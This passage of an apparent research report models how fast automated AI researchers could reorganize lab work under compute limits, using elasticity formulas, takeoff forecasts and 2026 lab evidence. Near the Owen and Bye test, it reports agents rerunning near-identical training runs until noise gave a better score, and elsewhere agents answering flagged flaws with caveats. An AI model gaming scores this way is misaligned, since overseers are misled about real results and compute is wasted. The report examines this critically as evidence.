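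Better research taste can sustain an explosion on its own if it improves faster than research gets harder. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Let β be the number of times research effort must double, each time efficiency doubles, to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Progress accelerates if m > β. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that 38% of simulations meet this condition. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved.

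Some of what this report calls reorganization, such as choosing experiments more carefully, would count as better taste in this model. But Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, writes that a shift to research that depends less on compute "isn't modeled" and might speed up takeoff, since laboratories with abundant labor could favor work that mostly needs labor.

Lifland adjusts the model's results by judgment instead. The model measures takeoff from when AI can replace a project's entire coding staff to when it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland raises the chance that this takes less than a year from 26% to 30%, and less than three years from 43% to 60%.

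Only part of this increase reflects a change in research methods. Lifland's other main reason is that AI would also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and he says this explains the larger adjustment for slower takeoffs. He does not say how much each reason contributes. He also thinks that unknown mistakes in the model would on average make takeoff slower, so the 4-point increase for takeoffs under a year is a net figure that does not isolate the effect of reorganization.

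The 2026 updates mainly changed other parts of the model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) included only minor changes to Daniel Kokotajlo's takeoff parameters. In August 2026, AI Futures Project began simulating the training run needed to turn better software into a better model, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. He still expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted, but now mainly because of automation of hardware and the economy.

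### Using only local elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a ρ at all. They ask how much a small improvement in AI raises research effort today, and treat the answer as a number that can change. In their model, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in an input. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They use existing estimates to set the return to research at about 1 and the third term at 6.5. Progress then accelerates if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive, since 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents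 is 9%, although they think it has been rising.

A shortage of compute would reduce the gain in research effort from 1% more labor, and σ determines how quickly that gain falls as labor grows. For example, with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the gain falls from 0.5% at today's mix of inputs to 0.06% after labor has grown 1,000-fold. If the laboratory then reorganized until its methods had a ρ of 0, the gain would return to 0.5%. A company that measured this gain every few months could see both the bottleneck and the recovery without knowing the production function.

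The disadvantage is that today's elasticity doesn't determine next year's. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then fails. Suppose training a model requires two kinds of computation, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that part may accelerate, but even reducing its compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Forecasting how long a spurt will last still requires assumptions about how the elasticities will change.

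### Why a changing ρ needs a reference point

The most obvious way to represent reorganization is to let ρ rise over time, but if the modeler changes only ρ in the CES formula, the result depends on the units used to measure the inputs.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and 1,000 researchers. If a modeler counts both in thousands, K is 100 and L is 1. With equal weights, raising ρ from −0.4 to 0 increases output from 3.9 to 10, as if the laboratory had become more than twice as productive. If the modeler instead counts the same chips in hundreds of thousands, K and L are both 1, and output is 1 for any value of ρ.

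To remove this problem, economists divide each variable by its value at a fixed reference point:

Y/Y₀ = [α(K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At the reference point every ratio equals 1, so output is Y₀ for any ρ. Changing ρ affects only how output responds as the inputs move away from that point. The earlier calculations in this report used this normalization implicitly by setting compute, labor and the pace of research to 1 at today's levels.

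Choosing today as the reference point also means assuming that laboratories' methods already suit their present mix of inputs, so they would gain nothing from reorganizing until the mix changed. If laboratories are already short of compute, the right reference point might have only a tenth of today's labor. Another tenfold increase in labor would then make research 1.6 times as fast at ρ = −0.4, instead of 2.4 times. Reorganizing would also immediately raise the pace by 29% with no new researchers.

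### Three ways to model adjustment

With the reference point fixed, ρ can move gradually from its short-run value to its long-run value:

ρ(t) = ρ_long + (ρ_short − ρ_long) × 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time since reorganization began, and h is the time it takes to close half of the remaining gap. The next table gives the pace of research relative to today's before any adjustment (ρ = −0.4), halfway through (ρ = −0.2) and at the end (ρ = 0). It holds compute at 1 and uses equal weights.

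| Labor | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |

Complete reorganization multiplies the pace by 1.29 when labor has grown tenfold and by 6.5 when labor has grown 1,000-fold. Most of the gain comes late in the reorganization. With 1,000 times the labor, closing the first half of the gap in ρ adds about 6 to the pace, and closing the second half adds 21.

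This formula is simple, but it gives no reason for ρ to change and attaches no cost to changing it. The extrapolation factor x gives a more concrete account of what researchers would be improving. In Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments, the number of experiments is proportional to x when hardware is fixed. If we measure x relative to its present value, the pace becomes

Y = [½x^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

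ρ can now stay at −0.4 throughout. To match the pace of 3.2 that a ρ of 0 would give with ten times the labor, x has to rise by 44%. To match the pace of 32 with 1,000 times the labor, it has to rise 7.8-fold. If experiments can now be 100 times smaller than a frontier run, they would have to become 780 times smaller and remain just as informative.

Unlike a higher ρ, a higher x speeds up research even if the laboratory hires nobody. A 7.8-fold rise in x would make research 2.3 times as fast with today's labor. Economists measuring σ at any moment would still find about 0.7, even though the ceiling on research speed had risen 7.8-fold. A laboratory can therefore be reorganizing successfully while its measured σ stays low.

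A steadily rising x also changes the conditions for an explosion. Suppose x grows in proportion to A^η, where η is between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, experiments remain the scarce input, and research effort eventually grows in proportion to x. The condition φ > 1 then becomes

φ + ηλ > 1

In Davidson and Houlden's median case, η must exceed 0.42, so x has to rise by at least a third every time algorithmic efficiency doubles. With λ = 1 and β = 1 − φ, the condition becomes η > β, the same as the AI Futures Model's condition for research taste. In both models, the condition holds only if researchers keep getting more out of each unit of compute quickly enough.

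Forethought claims that laboratories can run twice as many experiments when algorithms become twice as efficient, which corresponds to η = 1. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, and the condition is φ + λ > 1 even if σ is below 1. The dispute over near-frontier experiments can therefore matter more than the exact value of σ.

The remaining approach is to let laboratories choose among techniques but make them wait before they can switch. In Jones's production function, each technique suits a certain amount of labor, L\*. With compute fixed at 1 and equal weights, the pace is

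Y = [½ + ½(L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) × √L\*

If labor jumps to 1,000 units while the laboratory still uses a technique designed for L\* = 1, the pace is 4.9 with ρ = −0.4. A technique suited to 10 units of labor would raise the pace to 12, one suited to 100 would raise it to 24, and one suited to 1,000 would raise it to 32. Here ρ describes substitution within a technique, and the reference point changes when the laboratory adopts a new technique.

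The choice of formula affects the path even when the start and end are the same. If L\* closes half of its proportional gap, rising from 1 to about 32, the pace reaches 18. If ρ closes half of its gap instead, the pace reaches only 10. Two modelers could therefore agree on the long-run result and on how long half of the adjustment takes, but disagree by almost a factor of two about research speed at the halfway point.

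### Adjustment while labor keeps growing

A delay in switching techniques slows research more when labor grows faster. Suppose a laboratory always uses the technique that suited its labor force six months ago. If labor doubles every three months, the technique is designed for a quarter of the current labor, and the laboratory works at 91% of the pace it would reach with up-to-date methods. The figure is 46% if labor doubles every month and below 0.1% if it doubles every week.

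If labor grows steadily, a fixed delay in reorganizing slows a laboratory by a constant fraction but does not cap its pace. In a software explosion, however, labor doubles faster and faster, so a delay that hardly mattered at first would become a bottleneck unless the laboratory also learned to reorganize faster.

The next example uses the formula in which ρ rises from −0.4 toward 0. Labor grows tenfold every six months, while compute stays at 1. One laboratory closes half of the remaining gap in ρ every three months, and the other closes half every two years. The last two columns show a laboratory that never adjusts and one that is fully adjusted from the start.

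| Months | Labor | Fast adjustment | Slow adjustment | No adjustment | Complete adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 100 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 30 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 32 |
| 24 | 10,000 | 98 | 15 | 5.3 | 100 |

The fast laboratory is only about 16% ahead of the slow one after six months, which would be hard to notice in real data, but it is more than six times as fast after two years. Early results from automated research might therefore not show whether laboratories were adjusting fast enough to avoid a severe bottleneck later.

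After two years, the laboratory that adjusts slowly has closed only half of the gap in ρ, but it works almost three times as fast as the one that never adjusts. Its pace is still rising by about 75% every six months, while the other laboratory's pace has almost stopped rising.

The example assumes that labor grows at the same rate in every laboratory. In a software explosion, faster research would produce better AI and therefore more cognitive labor, so the fast laboratory would pull further ahead than the table shows. The example also assumes that reorganization takes no resources. If a laboratory had to use a fifth of its research compute to find better methods, its pace would be 20% lower at any given labor-to-compute ratio. That could leave the fast laboratory behind the slow one after six months, but would barely reduce its lead after two years.

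## How fast could automated researchers reorganize their work?

Forethought's claim that AI systems could reorganize research in days or weeks, instead of years or decades, relies on how fast they would think. In Forethought's later simulations, each AI researcher thinks at 30 times human speed. If people needed two years of pure thinking to reorganize a laboratory, these AI researchers would need 24 days. The roughly 20 years that engineers took to agree on unit drive for factories would shrink to eight months.

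But thinking faster doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish or for other people to change the systems they depend on.

### Which part sets the pace?

If the parts of a reorganization happen one after another, then

total time = thinking / speed + sequential runs + infrastructure

Thinking includes coding. Sequential runs are experiments that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Infrastructure covers work that takes time however fast anyone thinks, such as moving data, restarting clusters or installing equipment.

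Suppose, purely for illustration, that a laboratory needs 20 rounds of experiments to develop methods that use less compute. In each round, people think and write code for 25 days, then wait nine days for the runs. Changes to infrastructure take another 60 days. The reorganization then takes 740 days, or about two years, and thinking and writing code take about two-thirds of that time.

If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes five days instead of 500, but the whole reorganization still takes 245 days. That is only three times as fast as before, and the runs now take up almost three-quarters of the time. Even instant thinking would save only another five days. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The next table shows results for runs of different lengths.

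| Runs in each round take | Total with human thinking | Total with thinking 100 times faster | Slowest part with fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 561 days | 66 days | Infrastructure |
| 1 day | 580 days | 85 days | Infrastructure |
| 9 days | 740 days | 245 days | Runs |
| 30 days | 1,160 days | 665 days | Runs |

Infrastructure in AI research is mostly software, so some of those 60 days may be coding. If 50 of them are coding, and coding also becomes 100 times faster, the total with one-hour runs falls to 16 days. Forethought's "days or weeks" is possible if researchers can learn what they need from very short runs and make nearly all the other changes in code. But if each round needs a month of training, the reorganization takes at least 20 months.

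The laboratory could try to avoid waiting by testing several rounds at once. If each round compares two designs, twenty rounds run one after another take 40 runs over 180 days. Testing every combination of ten choices at once takes 1,024 runs, so two such batches would take 2,048 runs over 18 days. The laboratory would finish in a tenth of the time but use 51 times as much compute, the input it lacks. It could use far fewer runs if the choices didn't affect one another, but Gundlach and colleagues found that they often do.

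Measured speedups are well below 100-fold so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days, so Claude was roughly ten times as fast, assuming eight-hour workdays. The company presumably chose an impressive example, but the task was the kind of infrastructure work that could otherwise delay a reorganization.

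### Reasons to expect a quick change

A laboratory can move its chips to different work much faster than a factory can replace its machines. OpenAI had to do this in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on its most capable models, known as the Astra class. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors in the workloads OpenAI studied, and that total use fell by only around 2%.

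This is strong evidence that laboratories can find other uses for chips within days, but weaker evidence that they can reorganize research that fast. OpenAI measured how busy the processors were, not how much researchers learned from the experiments. The teams also moved to models they already had, much as German companies switched to fuels they already knew how to burn. In July, OpenAI had imposed stricter rules on its training environment, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reconfigured their workflows, although part of the drop came from a deliberate two-week pause.

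Automated researchers could also share what they learn more easily than people do. The owner of a French cotton mill might never find out why a competitor's mill worked better, whereas an AI agent can read another agent's code, data and failed attempts. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server. They exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing a result.

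Most of those experiments used openly available models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check a result by running the code again. If checking a result takes a near-frontier experiment, agents can share the claim immediately but must wait for compute to verify it. Identical copies may also make the same mistakes, in which case agreement among many copies is little better evidence than the confidence of one.

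Laboratories can also start reorganizing before they have fully automated research. In the illustrative case with nine-day runs, suppose that today's agents make thinking three times as fast. The reorganization would then take 407 days, so a laboratory that began about 13 months before full automation would have its new methods ready in time. But some methods make sense only once research labor is very abundant. A laboratory can design and test these on a small scale in advance, but it can't know exactly how much labor it will have or what that labor will be good at.

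Labs have already made rapid changes to the labor side of research. According to OpenAI, its coding agents worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organization until June 2026. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Attendance dropped at some teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These changes took a few months, but they replaced human labor with AI labor and did not necessarily reduce the compute needed per result.

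### What could slow it down?

Reorganizing research quickly also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI models may do little for research if the compute to run them grows slowly. A laboratory that wants its AI researchers to redesign everything in a week has to run a great many of them that week, and may have to take the chips from experiments.

New models can make earlier tests less reliable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 18, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). At that rate, two more models would appear during the 180 days of runs in the illustrative case. Many findings about training carry over to new models, so the laboratory would not have to repeat all of its work for each one. But if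 a new model responds differently to reinforcement learning, researchers have to check whether small experiments still predict large ones, which takes some full-scale runs.

Making AI researchers more capable also requires training new models. In one version of Forethought's simulations, laboratories retrain models from scratch and use part of their software progress to shorten the training. For example, a threefold gain in efficiency lets a laboratory finish a three-month run in one month on the same chips. The laboratory then gets an equally good model sooner instead of a better model after three months.

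People may also want to slow the process down. Forethought's simulations leave out any pause to understand new developments, make the systems safe or assess legal risks. Such pauses matter more as the rest of the process gets faster. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 was almost three times as long as the five days of thinking in the illustrative case.

Another objection is that labs have been short of compute for years, so they may already have made the easy savings. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Staff evidently consider compute scarcer than colleagues. If research follows a Cobb-Douglas function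 with constant returns, these answers imply a weight of 0.59 on compute and that the agents raise output by about 23%. These estimates are rough because they rest on two hypothetical questions, and three months is too short for much reorganization.

Other researchers expect to cope better with less compute. In interviews for *AI 2027*, which Forethought cites, researchers guessed that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. Sholto Douglas's guess about Gemini would imply an 80% slowdown for the same cut, if cutting compute slows progress by the same factor that adding it speeds progress up. The interviews covered only a tenfold reduction, but 900 times the labor would leave each researcher with a 900th of the compute.

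Labs have probably made most of the compute savings that take little work, but they had less reason to pursue those that take a lot, because skilled researchers have been scarce as well as chips. Few labs would have had their best people try hundreds of combinations of settings on tiny models, or reread every old training log, when those people could be working on the next release. Cheap AI labor would make such savings worthwhile, but it would not help with savings that nobody knows how to make.

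### Can AI systems choose the right experiments?

Reorganizing research well requires judgment about which experiments to run and which results to trust. If AI systems lack that judgment, people have to supply it at human speed. Adding one day of human review per round to the fastest version of the illustrative case would lengthen it from 16 days to 36.

Anthropic tested one part of this judgment with records of its researchers working alongside Claude. It picked 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April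 2026.

These results don't show that AI has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the company chose moments when the human decision could have been better. The improvement between models is more informative, but the 64% is based on 129 cases, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The judge was also a Claude model, evaluating other Claude models. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a much smaller decision than choosing which experiments a laboratory can do without.

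Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents were very good at improving a score on a small problem, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Finding small experiments that reliably predict results on larger models is the harder part of saving compute.

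OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. Over the previous six months, they had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

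By October, agents' estimated success rate on tasks of that length had reached 35%, up from 13% in March, according to Infobae's account of OpenAI's November report. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but 35% of requests to launch them. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement could have come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

The same report describes who came up with the main ideas behind recent models. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, those working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections from a company with an interest in the outcome,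 but they suggest that AI has begun to help design research as well as carry it out.

Independent tests have been less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments on rented processors, but the graders judged both of the agents' papers clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

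The agents began with reasonable ideas, close to those of the human researchers, but gave them up after small tests that were too weak to show whether the ideas worked. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused. AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. If these agents had worked 100 times faster, they would have reached the same unsuccessful results within hours.

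Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Misplaced trust in weak small experiments is the most worrying problem for a laboratory trying to save compute, because its new methods would depend even more on small experiments.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something closer to the work of a frontier laboratory. They asked agents to invent a new way to train a model after pretraining and compared the results with a recently published human method that the agents had not seen. Each agent had 3,000 processor-hours. The best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain with about the same training time and seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

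Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. This wastes compute, and someone then has to discover that the improvement isn't real. Newer models at best partly reproduced the human method, even though their training data probably included it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several negative experiments. An AI laboratory could therefore be slow to adopt even a published method.

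The large experiment with 936 agents had similar results. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people, without knowing which were which. The agents scored higher for experimental rigor (9.02 out of 10, against 7.00) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45), iXBT reports in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests. This pattern is more convincing than the small difference in novelty scores, because AI judges may not recognize novelty well.

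Forethought's claim concerns AI systems that can do everything a human researcher does, so none of this refutes it. Current systems can't do that, and their judgment seems to be improving. But if execution continues to improve faster than judgment, the first laboratories with abundant AI labor will be able to reorganize quickly but will need longer to work out which reorganization is good.

### New methods or new chips?

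A software intelligence explosion by definition uses fixed hardware, but laboratories keep buying chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's newer, somewhat lower estimate is that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

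At these growth rates, a laboratory's compute increases by only about 5% during a 16-day reorganization, roughly doubles during a 245-day one, and grows 6.5- to 11-fold during a 740-day one. Reorganization matters most in the 16-day case, because the laboratory has no other way to relieve the shortage in time. In the 740-day case, new chips will have raised the maximum research speed by about as much as many of the savings discussed earlier, although the laboratory still benefits from both.

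Hardware growth would take 34 months at the faster rate, or 44 months at the slower one, to match the 30-fold gain from the earlier menu of techniques. A laboratory that achieved the same gain through better methods in eight months would therefore be more than two years ahead of one that waited for chips.

The comparison depends on how a laboratory uses its new chips. If it uses them to make its frontier training runs larger, the number of near-frontier experiments may not rise. More chips also allow more AI researchers to run, so each researcher doesn't necessarily get more compute. World totals don't show what any one company can buy. A laboratory that suddenly automated its research could reassign its existing chips within a week, but would have to wait for a supplier to deliver more.

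Steady hardware growth might delay reorganization. If researchers expect twice as much compute in seven months, a method that takes a year to develop and doubles results per unit of compute looks less attractive. They may postpone large experiments instead. A laboratory that can't get more chips has a stronger reason to change its methods, so adjustment could be faster in a real shortage than past behavior suggests.

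### What would fast adjustment look like?

The overall pace of progress is a poor early test of how fast automated researchers reorganize their work, because the earlier simulation gave similar results for fast and slow adjustment over the first six months. Measuring the reorganization more directly could distinguish the two sooner.

| Measurement | Fast adjustment | Slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|
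| Improvements confirmed at full scale, per unit of research compute | Rise within months of a jump in AI labor | Stay flat while AI labor multiplies |
| Time from an idea to its use in a frontier model | Falls along with coding time | Stays at several months because of waiting for runs |
| Size of the typical experiment relative to a frontier run | Shrinks, and results still hold at full scale | Stays the same, or shrinks while more results fail at full scale |
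| Human decisions needed between experiments | Become rare | Take up a growing share of the total time |
| Confirmed improvements after a cut in compute | Recover within weeks | Recover only when the compute returns |

A rise in the number of experiments does not by itself show that researchers have reorganized their work. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown. Researchers may have learned to run smaller experiments, or they may only have had more chips. Publishing the typical compute per experiment, and how often the results held up in larger models, would help distinguish these explanations.

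OpenAI published how quickly it found other work for its processors after the August restrictions on Astra-class models. The restrictions would have been a useful natural experiment if it had also counted how many of the improvements found on other models later worked on Astra. That count could have shown whether researchers kept learning about their best model with less access to it, or only kept the processors busy.
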